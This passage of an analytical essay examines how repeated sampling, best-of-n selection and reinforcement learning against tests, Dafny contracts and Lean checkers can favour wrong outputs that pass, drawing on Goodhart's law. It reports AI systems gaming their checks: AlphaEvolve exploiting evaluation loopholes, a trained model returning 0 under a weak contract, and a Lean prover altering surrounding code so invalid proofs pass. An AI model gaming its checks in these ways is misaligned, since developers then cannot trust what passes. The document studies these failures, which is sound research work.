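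They built a model of this from measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt is right with probability 0.87 on an easy task and 0.13 on a hard one, and the tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. It follows that 4% of accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard tasks, whichever attempt they come from. But the mix of tasks that still need an answer changes quickly:

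| Attempt | Hard tasks, as a share of those still unanswered | Wrong programs, as a share of those accepted at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 62% |

By the fourth attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and the share of wrong programs among those accepted on that attempt is close to its limit of 63%. The share among all accepted programs rises more slowly, from 16% with a budget of one attempt to 28% with an unlimited budget, because most accepted programs come from the first attempt.

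Real models varied in how closely they followed this pattern. The false-positive rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

If mistakes are serious, a rising false-positive rate means that extra attempts can do more harm than good. To measure this, Stroebl and colleagues took 200 samples per HumanEval task and gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. A task with no passing program scored 0. They shuffled the order of the samples 1,000 times and computed the average reward for each number of attempts up to 200. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the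 best number was zero.

In the two-group model, the limit comes from the falling ratio of right programs to false positives. The ratio is about five on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second, and 0.7 on the third. If a false positive does twice as much harm as a right program does good, only the first attempt is worth making. A cap on attempts therefore helps by leaving hard tasks unanswered, and it does not improve the answers to any particular task.

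The false positives look more like poor work than clever exploits of the tests. They followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did. When the researchers read ten of them, they found mostly logical errors and mishandled edge cases, and some programs that were too slow. So a share of unintended solutions that rises with the sampling budget is not evidence that the model is looking for gaps in the tests.

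### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for the same problem in mathematics. The usual automatic check compares a model's final answer with the known answer and ignores the reasoning, so it can accept false positives, which are solutions with the right final answer but a serious flaw in the argument. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described the steps it would take, performed none of them, and stated the correct answer.

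Human annotators read the solutions step by step because even GPT-4o was poor at spotting the flaws. The problems came from the MATH benchmark, the harder AIME competition, and Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. The researchers generated up to 256 solutions per problem and tried several search methods, including two that build a solution one step at a time.

Automatic accuracy and annotator-judged accuracy both generally rose with the number of samples, but a gap remained at every sample count. More sampling therefore produced additional sound solutions without eliminating the unsound ones. The model tested on all three benchmarks had a higher false-positive rate on the harder ones. The formula for the unintended share would predict this if flawed solutions reach the right answer about equally often on each benchmark.

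General-purpose models had higher false-positive rates on AIME than models specialised in mathematics. Specialisation mattered more than size here. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

The result most directly comparable to the two-task example concerns *pass@N*, which counts a problem as solved if any of N solutions reaches the right answer. On AIME, the researchers compared it with picking the solution scored highest by a reward model, a separate model trained to judge solutions. Pass@N was far ahead on the automatic check, but much of its lead disappeared when the annotators read the solutions. This is to be expected if the additional problems that pass@N counts as solved are hard ones, where the model seldom reasons correctly but sometimes reaches the right number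 anyway.

These results are weaker evidence about sampling alone than the programming results are. Most of the methods used a reward model to choose among solutions or steps, so Wang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of drawing more samples. The annotators also read solutions to only about 100 problems per benchmark, and the study did not include models that reason at length before answering.

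### Proof checkers as "oracles"

Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their conclusions. They class these checkers as oracles, meaning checks without false positives, because they consider any accepted proof guaranteed to be correct. Wang and colleagues also write that formal proofs avoid the problem, but add that translating informal mathematics into a formal language remains difficult.

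That guarantee covers only the statement as written. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the verified programs in their benchmark, five for each combination of language and task source. About 9% of the programs' specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. A proof checker with no false positives against the formal statement can therefore still have a substantial false-positive rate against what the author intended.

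Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verified but Vacuous*, using tests hidden from the model. Their system uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write a specification, a program and a proof in Dafny, then translates the verified program into Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) failed the hidden tests. On a harder one, 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation or the tests rather than a weak specification. Passing the hidden tests also did not show that a specification was adequate. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed them on the harder benchmark, only 535 also passed a set of checks that included running the specification itself on correct and incorrect outputs.

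Vempaty and colleagues also rebuilt another group's system, which put little pressure on the model to state what a program should achieve. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on HumanEval, but about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Accepting 99.1% of programs shifts their distribution by only 0.013 bits, so the accepted programs were about as good as the model's programs in general. Of all the programs the system wrote, 77.4% passed the HumanEval+ tests.

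Neither group reported how these figures change with the number of attempts, so they show how common the problem is under formal checks but not whether it grows with more attempts. By the derivation, the share stays the same as attempts increase if the specification is fixed and the attempts are independent. Across a collection of tasks, the share should rise with the number of attempts wherever the intended program needs a long proof and the specification also accepts a trivial program, because most of the additional passing answers on those tasks will be trivial programs.

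## Choosing the best-scoring output among those that pass

A developer who wants a fast sorting program might ask a model for many programs, discard those that fail the check, time the rest and keep the fastest. Under the contract with the missing line, a program that always returns the empty list passes the check and runs faster than any true sort, because a true sort has to read its input. If the model produces even one such program, the developer will keep it instead of a true sort.

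Suppose that every unintended program runs faster than every intended one. Let u be the unintended share and m the number of accepted programs. The search returns a true sort only if all m programs are true sorts, so

P(the returned program is unintended) = 1 − (1 − u)^m.

With u = 0.1%, this probability is 1% for m = 10, 63% for m = 1,000 and nearly 100% for m = 10,000. A search that returned the first accepted program would be wrong 0.1% of the time, whatever its budget. Collecting 1,000 accepted sorting programs takes about 3,300 attempts, far fewer than Goedel-Prover made on its hardest theorems.

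Here the argument works as stated.

No other second score could produce a higher unintended share from the same candidates, because the search can return an unintended program only if the m candidates include one. The probability of that is at most m × u, so choosing the best of ten can raise a share of 0.1% to at most 1%. Quantilizers, which sample from a top fraction instead of taking the best, rely on a similar limit.

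### Which outputs reach the highest scores

The formula holds only if every unintended output scores higher than any intended one, and many do not. A program that sorts correctly but drops repeated elements does nearly all the work of a true sort, so it is barely faster. If only one unintended program in ten is a real shortcut, the share to use in the formula is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and the fastest of 1,000 accepted programs is a shortcut about 10% of the time.

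A second score unrelated to whether a program is intended, such as the alphabetical order of its variable names, leaves the share at 0.1%. Other scores can lower the share. For example, the developer could run each accepted program on twenty lists and count how often the output contains exactly the elements of the input. True sorts would get full marks, and a program that returns the empty list would score lower.

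The case is harder when the best outputs are intended but even rarer than the shortcuts. Suppose one accepted program in 1,000 is a shortcut, and one in 100,000 is an intended program that scores higher than any shortcut.

| Accepted programs compared (m) | Unintended, if shortcuts always win | Unintended, if one program in 100,000 beats them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
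| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | less than 0.01% |

In the right-hand column, stronger search makes the result worse and then better. A developer who stopped at 10,000 would conclude that the argument was right, but continuing to a million would reverse that conclusion.

The general condition follows from the odds formula given with the premises. Among outputs that score at least s,

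odds of unintended to intended = p(U)/p(I) × P(score ≥ s, given U) / P(score ≥ s, given I).

As s rises, the unintended share approaches 100% if the last ratio grows without limit, and 0% if it shrinks to zero. The ratio can grow even if unintended outputs don't have a higher average score. Suppose the scores of intended outputs follow a normal distribution and one intended output in a million reaches the threshold. If unintended outputs score one standard deviation higher on average, they make up 8% of the outputs above the threshold. If they have the same average but twice the standard deviation, they make up 90%.

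### Extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation

This failure is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest value also selects for noise. The fastest program in a timing test was probably lucky as well as fast.
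- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- **Extremal:** the highest values of the proxy occur in unusual cases, where its ordinary relation to the goal no longer holds.
- **Adversarial:** some other agent manipulates the proxy for its own purposes.

Choosing a sorting program by speed is an example of the extremal kind. Among programs that actually sort, faster ones are better, and a developer who times a few dozen accepted programs will probably see only those. Speed stops indicating quality only at the very top of the ranking, among programs that are fast because they do not sort.

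*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the problem in nearly the same terms as the argument examined here. It says that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that "optimizing too hard" leads away from typical outputs. It also warns that weak optimization may give no sign of the problem. In the sorting example, a developer who inspects 50 programs, each the fastest of ten accepted programs, has a 60% chance of finding that all 50 are true sorts. If the developer then starts picking the fastest of 10,000, almost every program returned will be wrong.

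According to *Embedded Agency*, as optimization gets stronger, the regressional variant tends to appear first, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial variants. Correcting for noisy timings would therefore be no evidence that the search is safe from shortcuts.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a closely related problem *edge instantiation*. He argues that for most goals someone might write down, the highest-scoring option lies at an edge of the space of possibilities and looks bizarre to the person who wrote the goal. He also expects the problem to be hard to patch, because after a rule excludes one bizarre option, the next one scores highest.

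The sorting contract shows how this happens and how it can end. Suppose the developer notices the empty lists and adds a line requiring the output to be as long as the input. The fastest accepted program may now be one that fills the list with zeros. Another line requiring every output element to occur in the input rules out the zeros but still permits a program that repeats the input's first element. The complete condition, that the output is a rearrangement of the input, makes the contract strong, and the patching can stop. Yudkowsky worries about goals for which nobody can write such a condition.

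### Where the extreme values are

Every output either passes or fails a formal check. No program passes more fully than another, so any extreme values that the search selects must come from something other than the check.

Usually it comes from the second score, but it can also come from how improbable a passing output is under the base distribution. If the check accepts one output in a million, every success is unusual for that generator, even when the search treats all passing outputs alike. The generator's ordinary outputs are then a poor guide to the ones that pass, as in the earlier example of an honest solution that takes 200 steps.

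An output that passes a one-in-a-million check is equally improbable whether the search finds it on the first attempt or the millionth. But the winning second score tends to become more extreme as a larger budget lets the search try more candidates.

### When harder selection hurts

Second scores often measure part of what the developer wants, with some error. Whether it then pays to select harder depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with the equation

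M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal, M is the measure used for ranking, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They keep only the top fraction α of candidates, ranked by M, and work out what happens to G as α shrinks. In most of their results, ξ is independent of G.

Comparing the best and worst candidates explains the results. Let G range from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. To reach a threshold t, the best candidate needs a discrepancy of at least t − 1 and the worst needs one of at least t. The ratio of the best candidate's probability of reaching t to the worst's measures how strongly the selection still favors good candidates.

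| Distribution of the discrepancy | Ratio as the threshold rises | Effect of harder selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | keeps growing | keeps helping |
| Exponential | stays the same | stops helping |
| Power law | shrinks towards 1 | helps at first, then hurts |

If discrepancies are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1, the best candidate is about 22,000 times as likely as the worst to reach any threshold above 1. If G is uniformly distributed, its average reaches 0.90 when only the top 10% are kept, and stays there however much stricter the selection becomes.

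A power law makes very large discrepancies far more common. Suppose the density of ξ falls in proportion to x^−3.5. The best candidate is then 5.7 times as likely as the worst to reach a threshold of 2, but only 1.03 times as likely to reach a threshold of 100. A score of 100 provides almost no information about G, because the discrepancy accounts for nearly all of the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that as the threshold increases, the average of G first rises and then falls back to its unselected value. Within the selected group, M and G become negatively correlated.

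For discrepancies with such heavy tails, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If M and G have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 49%.

If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. M predicts the goal very well among the top-scoring outputs when the goal has the heavier tail. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this may happen only under very strict selection. In one of their examples, the standard deviation of the discrepancy ξ is 1/256 of that of the goal G, so M looks nearly perfect. The correlation turns negative only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million, which no ordinary test of the measure would reach.

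The independence assumption is hard to defend for shortcuts, because they score well by leaving the job undone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that without independence, the average of G can fall towards minus infinity as selection gets stricter. This can happen when the largest discrepancies are most common among the worst candidates, even if the discrepancy averages zero at every value of G.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and classify what happens as the threshold on M rises:

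| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among selected candidates | Average of G |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The 2024 paper uses "strong" for a negative correlation, which is a less severe outcome than a goal at its minimum.

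Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are jointly normal and G varies more than ξ, the outcome is benign even if the two are dependent. In their other case, large discrepancies go with low values of G, and the average of G shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(b−1), where t is the threshold and b describes how quickly the discrepancy's tail thins out. For b = 3, doubling the threshold divides the average of G by four. A thinner tail makes G fall faster because a very large discrepancy then requires an even smaller value of G.

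The sorting example is strong in the 2025 sense. If G is 1 for a true sort and 0 for anything else, the average of G falls from 0.999 towards 0 as m increases. This fall doesn't require a heavy tail, only that shortcuts rank highest. If every accepted program were a true sort and the only problem were noisy timings, choosing the fastest might yield a slightly slower program than expected, but it would still sort.

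### Early experiments with learned scorers

The first measurements of the harm from choosing the best-scoring of many outputs used trained models as scorers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write many solutions to each grade-school math problem. A second model, trained to predict whether a solution was correct, picked the best one. Accuracy improved as the number of solutions rose to about 400 per problem, then declined. The researchers attributed the decline to the greater chance that a larger pool contains a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly.

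*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured the same effect under more controlled conditions. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then used a small model to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer typically rose to a peak and then fell. The change in that score fit the simple curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and α and β are constants for a given scorer. The peak is at d = α/(2β), so for the same α, a smaller β allows more selection before the large model's score starts to fall.

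The paper also discusses how variants of Goodhart's law might apply. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a scorer may learn to favor length, and selection will then produce longer answers that are no better. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects, because they considered the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a scorer, but they cautioned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

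Both experiments support the idea that selection can go too far, but neither used a formal check. A learned scorer makes errors on all kinds of outputs, and a large enough pool will contain some that score well because of those errors. Running time and program length, by contrast, are measured directly. A stopwatch can accurately time the program that returns an empty list, but choosing that program is still wrong because the developer wanted speed only from programs that sort.

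### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve provides evidence for cases where the scorer is an ordinary program. It keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluation program written for the task runs and scores each new version, and the versions that score well are then rewritten further. The system cannot edit the evaluation program.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, most of which involved finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them and matched it on 36. The researchers also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the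 evaluation instead of genuine solutions.

Their first problem asked for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluation program estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up proposing a highly irregular one that exploited the sampling and got "impossibly high scores". The researchers say that if they tried again, they would exclude such functions by allowing only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, an approach that had worked on several related problems.

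Another problem, in which the score was faulty and later repaired, was to find how few triangles a large graph can contain, given the proportion of possible edges it has. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for 100 graphs, plotted each by its edge density and triangle density, and joined neighboring points with straight lines. Smaller areas under the lines scored better. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two achievable points can pass below it, through combinations that no graph achieves. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and the resulting area was smaller than the area under the proven curve.

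The researchers then replaced the straight lines with a mathematical bound on how fast the boundary can rise between points. No set of points could then score better than the true boundary, and the same search method converged to the correct curve. The argument requires that unintended outputs can score higher than any intended one, and the change made that impossible.

A third case more closely resembles an incomplete specification. The problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a square grid except for one cell in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every grid size, but the evaluation program tested only sizes that were perfect squares. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found the optimum for all perfect squares. One of the resulting programs had the best possible score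 but did only part of what the prompt requested, because it performed inconsistently on other sizes.

The researchers anticipated other loopholes. In a search for polygons with many equal distances between corners, they designed the score so that moving some points very close together or far apart would not improve it. In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, rounding errors could have made nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch, so the researchers required all the contacts to lie within a box of limited size.

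Users outside the development team had similar experiences. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The system frequently exploited the evaluation. One participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." In one exploit, the system created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. A separate AI agent reviewed each experiment before it began and caught many known kinds of loophole, but new ones still commonly emerged during the search.

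*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes apparently perfect scores that came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring. Keeping the evaluation program fixed throughout the search made such scores easier to detect.

These cases are good evidence that searching for high scores finds faults in scoring programs. They are weaker evidence of how often it does, because none of the studies reports how the share of exploits changes with the length of the search. Several of the faults were also in how outputs were checked rather than in the specification. The redefined list length exploited the evaluation program itself, and the irregular functions exploited an approximation that a formal proof would not allow.

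AlphaEvolve can also build up an exploit in stages, unlike a developer who draws m programs and keeps the best. Suppose an exploit requires two changes to a program, and the language model makes each with probability 1 in 1,000. Independent attempts would need about a million tries to produce both. If the first change improves the score, AlphaEvolve can keep it and then look for the second, finding both in about 2,000 tries. The formula 1 − (1 − u)^m can therefore greatly underestimate the probability that such a system returns an unintended output within m tries.

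The same ability also helps find intended outputs, and many of the high scores were real. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Mathematicians want as many spheres as possible, and they can rigorously verify a proposed arrangement. When the second score is the goal itself and a proof confirms its value, choosing the highest-scoring output also chooses the one that best meets the goal.

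Developers could avoid extreme scores by using only a pass/fail check, but then the search would have nothing to guide it towards a first success. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that without a smooth score designed for the problem, this kind of search tends to stall or exploit loopholes. A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues faced this choice in a problem about slicing edges with hyperplanes. Partial credit for slicing most edges would help the search, but "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the development team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still ranking complete ones first.

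## Training a model against the check

Unlike drawing more samples and choosing among them, reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters to make outputs like the successful ones more likely. In the simplest version, an output earns a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.

Under the sorting contract, a true sort and a program that returns the empty list both earn 1, so the reward does not favor either. For a task in isolation, training leaves a rare loophole rare or makes it rarer. But a language model uses the same parameters for every task, so a trick that passes on many tasks can spread, even to tasks the model could have solved properly.

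### How the update works

The training runs described below all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. As Tan explains, the model writes a group of K outputs for the same task. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. If k of the K outputs pass, each passing output has an advantage of √((K − k)/k). For groups of eight:

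| Programs that pass | Advantage of each passing program | Advantage of each failing program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

If each program passes with probability J, a group of K programs contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − J^K − (1 − J)^K. For groups of eight, this is 94% when J is 0.3 but less than 1% when J is 0.001. The model therefore learns most from tasks that it solves only some of the time.

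Within a group, a wrong program that passes the check gets the same advantage as a true sort, but across tasks, the advantage is larger when fewer programs pass. If only one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 times what it would be if four passed. The earlier calculations showed that accepted programs are more often unintended on hard tasks, so this weighting gives unintended programs extra influence.

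### With a penalty for leaving the base distribution

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Let P be the distribution of the model's outputs during training, p the base distribution and b the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

average reward under P − b × KL(P, p),

where the KL divergence uses natural logarithms instead of bits. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

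P*(o) = p(o) exp(r(o)/b) / Z,

where r(o) is the reward for the output o, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximize is then equal to

b log Z − b × KL(P, P*).

Only the last term depends on P. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is P = P*.

This optimum multiplies the base probability of every passing output by exp(1/b)/Z and that of every failing output by 1/Z. Intended and unintended outputs both pass, so the ratio between them does not change:

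P*(U) / P*(I) = p(U) / p(I).

For the sorting contract, weaker penalties raise the pass rate without affecting the unintended share:

| Penalty weight b | Pass rate at the optimum | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 54% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.1% |

As b approaches zero, P* approaches the base distribution conditioned on V. Sampling until one program passes produces the same distribution, so neither training to this optimum nor using a very large search budget changes the mix of passing outputs.

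A simpler training method, expert iteration, has a similar limit. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used it in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* to train models that write Lean proofs. The model attempts many problems, Lean checks the proofs, and the model is trained to imitate those that pass. A model that perfectly imitated all its passing outputs for a task would reproduce the base distribution conditioned on V. But each round concentrates on problems that earlier rounds did not solve, so a growing share of the new training data comes from hard problems, where unintended solutions may make up more of the passing outputs.

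The result for the KL penalty holds only when intended and unintended outputs earn the same reward. If the reward includes a second score, the ratio of unintended to intended outputs changes by a factor of exp((r(U) − r(I))/b), where r(U) is the reward for unintended outputs and r(I) is the reward for intended ones. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for very short programs, and only the wrong sorting programs are short enough to earn it. With b = 0.1, the unintended share rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. With b = 0.01, it rises to 96%. When the penalty is weak, a small bonus can increase the unintended share as much as picking the fastest of thousands of accepted programs does.

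### Without a penalty

Tan trained without a KL penalty, so a model whose outputs all pass the check gets the highest possible average reward, whether those outputs are correct sorts or empty lists. Which outputs the model learns to produce depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

A simplified model shows the direction. Treat all true sorts as one option, all wrong programs that pass as a second, and all failing programs as a third. Give each option an adjustable number θ, and let its probability be proportional to exp(θ). This is a *softmax* policy. The pass rate is J = P(I) + P(U), and raising an option's θ by a small amount changes J by that amount times

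P(option) × (reward of the option − J).

If training moves each θ in proportion to its effect on J, then θ for true sorts rises at the rate P(I)(1 − J), and θ for wrong programs rises at the rate P(U)(1 − J). The logarithm of the ratio P(U)/P(I) is the difference between these two values of θ, so it changes at the rate

(P(U) − P(I)) (1 − J).

Each update strengthens an option in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so if unintended programs are rarer than intended ones, they fall further behind. For the sorting contract, as the pass rate rises from 30% to 99%, the unintended share falls from 1 in 1,001 to about 1 in 15,000. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes the speed of this shift but not its direction.

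The direction reverses if unintended programs are more common at the start, because training without a penalty enlarges whichever majority it starts with. On the hard task from the discussion of sampling, an unintended program was ten times as likely as an intended one, so 91% of accepted programs were unintended. In the simplified model, training raises that share above 99.99% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%.

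These are average rates, and a real run has to estimate them from samples. On the hard task, only about one in 11,000 groups of eight programs would contain one that passes, so training might never get started. Chance also affects rare loopholes on easier tasks. Tan's main run sampled eight programs on each of about 13 visits to a training task, or about 105 programs per task. A loophole with a probability of 0.0003 has a 3% chance of appearing among 105 programs. But the run covered 618 tasks and about 65,000 programs, so if the loophole had that probability on every task, it would appear about 20 times.

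### How a loophole spreads from task to task

Correct programs for different tasks usually have little in common, while a program that returns 0 or an empty list looks almost the same whatever the task. So an update that makes such a program more likely on one task will probably make it more likely on others.

To see the effect, suppose that a single shared parameter controls how often the model uses a trick, and that the model uses it with probability c on every task. The contracts of a fraction w of the tasks accept it. Averaging the earlier formula over all tasks, the shared parameter changes at the rate

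c × (w − average pass rate).

Training makes the trick more common whenever it passes the check more often than the model's average program. A trick that works on 5% of contracts will spread in a model that passes on 2% of its attempts, but training will suppress it in a model that passes on 80%. So crude tricks are more dangerous when the model is weak or the tasks are hard.

The shared trick can overtake an intended solution even if it would lose to that solution in training on a single task. Suppose there are 600 tasks, the trick works on 20% of them, the average pass rate is 2%, and the model uses the trick 0.3% of the time. The trick's parameter then rises at a rate of 0.003 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.00054. Suppose also that one of the tasks is sorting, that the model writes a true sort 30% of the time on it, and that only this task affects the parameter for true sorts. That parameter rises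 at 0.3 × 0.7 / 600 = 0.00035. The trick's parameter therefore rises faster, even though the model writes true sorts a hundred times as often as it uses the trick on this task. If sorting were the only task, the parameter for true sorts would rise faster.

If the trick started at 0.03% instead, its share would initially fall relative to true sorts but rise relative to intended solutions that the model writes less than about 3% of the time. On tasks where the model never writes an intended solution, every passing sample uses the trick, so training reinforces only the trick.

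Real networks differ from this simplified model in ways that can make tricks more or less common. A network can learn to recognize contracts that accept the trick and use it only on those tasks. On those tasks w is 1, so the trick can keep spreading until every attempt passes. But learning Dafny's syntax, or how to state a condition that stays true throughout a loop, helps the model on many tasks. As its honest pass rate rises, tricks that work on only a few contracts become less rewarding than honest attempts.

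The KL penalty is also less reassuring when tasks share parameters. It preserves the ratio of unintended to intended outputs if training reaches the optimum on every task. A network that cannot change its behavior on one task without affecting others may not reach that optimum, so the ratio may change.

### Weak contracts in Dafny training

Tan's experiment is the most direct test of these ideas, because Dafny worked correctly and the weakness was in the contracts. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny tasks from a collection of ordinary programming problems and evaluated it on 265 others. The reward function gave 0 to any program that altered the contract or used known commands for bypassing verification.

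| | Reward on training tasks | Reward on validation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.022 |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Programs that only compiled earned 0.1, so these rewards are not exact pass rates. A validation reward of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified, compared with at most 2.2% before training. Over the last 70 steps, the reward rose on the training tasks but fell on the validation tasks, which suggests overfitting.

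To find out where the gains came from, Tan read the model's answers to five validation prompts, which the run had logged at every evaluation. The contract for one problem, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least 0, which left the same gap as in the ladder example. The model's program returned 0 for every input, and Dafny accepted it.

In another logged problem, about the remaining area of a farm, the contract defined a function that calculates the answer, and the model wrote a program that called it. Tan also counts this as "specification hacking", because the model did not have to work out the calculation. But the program returns the right area for every valid input, so someone who needed such a program would have no reason to reject it. It was therefore an intended output, even though the task was a poor exercise for the model.

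The logged answers also became shorter during training and came to repeat the same templates. A few simple tricks spreading across tasks would produce this pattern, but so could the model learning short, correct solutions to easy problems.

The diagnosis is based on only those five prompts, about 2% of the validation set, and Tan describes the analysis as diagnostic rather than exhaustive. The analysis does not measure what fraction of all the verified programs exploited weak contracts, or how that fraction changed during training. Returning 0 may already have been the untrained model's most common passing answer to the Cowbell contract. The experiment shows that a model trained against a sound check can write unintended programs, but not that training raised their share of verified programs.

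Tan then tried to remove the faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues on how well the contract matched the problem, how much of the solution it revealed, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the collection used in the first run. Some of the rejected tasks may have had adequate contracts but been too easy.

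When Tan repeated the training on the filtered tasks, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. Tan interprets the lower rewards as a sign that the filtered tasks measure real ability better, which is plausible, but the tasks were also harder, came from more sources and required a different answer format. A model whose programs nearly always compile but never verify could also get a reward of 0.097. We therefore can't use the difference between the two runs to determine how much of the first run's success was unintended.

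A third run suggests that training can help even after such filtering. Tan used a 30-billion-parameter model, allowed it up to four attempts per task and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks with a verified program rose from 5.4% to 32.5%. In the validation logs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so little of the improvement came from repairing failed programs.

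This run's reward also included a second score, which was 0.75^(t − 1) for a program that verified on attempt t, so a success on the fourth attempt earned only 0.42. If a contract accepts both a trivial program and a longer intended one, this kind of reward favors whichever is easier to get right on the first attempt. The filter reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because the filter relies on a language model to judge each contract.

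### Faults in the software that checks Lean proofs

The other training cases involve bugs or gaps in checking software. The accepted proofs did not establish the stated theorem, so these cases are only indirect evidence for an argument about outputs that meet their specification. They are still useful because the update depends on the reward and not on why an output earned it. A fault in the checker may also let through a false proof of almost any theorem, in which case w is close to 1 and training can reinforce exploiting the fault even in a strong model.

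The best measurements come from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. The team trained it with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty. Around the 80th training step, the proportion of proofs that passed surged. The team found that the checker confirmed that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but let the model alter the surrounding code in ways that made invalid proofs pass.

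The team added a check that examines the structure of the whole file, then resumed training from step 80. It compared the resulting model with the one that had continued under the old checks, using proofs that each wrote for 1,024 training problems:

| | Old checks, step 100 | Repaired checks, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that passed the old checks | 999 | 702 |
| Proofs that also passed the repaired checks | 286 | 499 |
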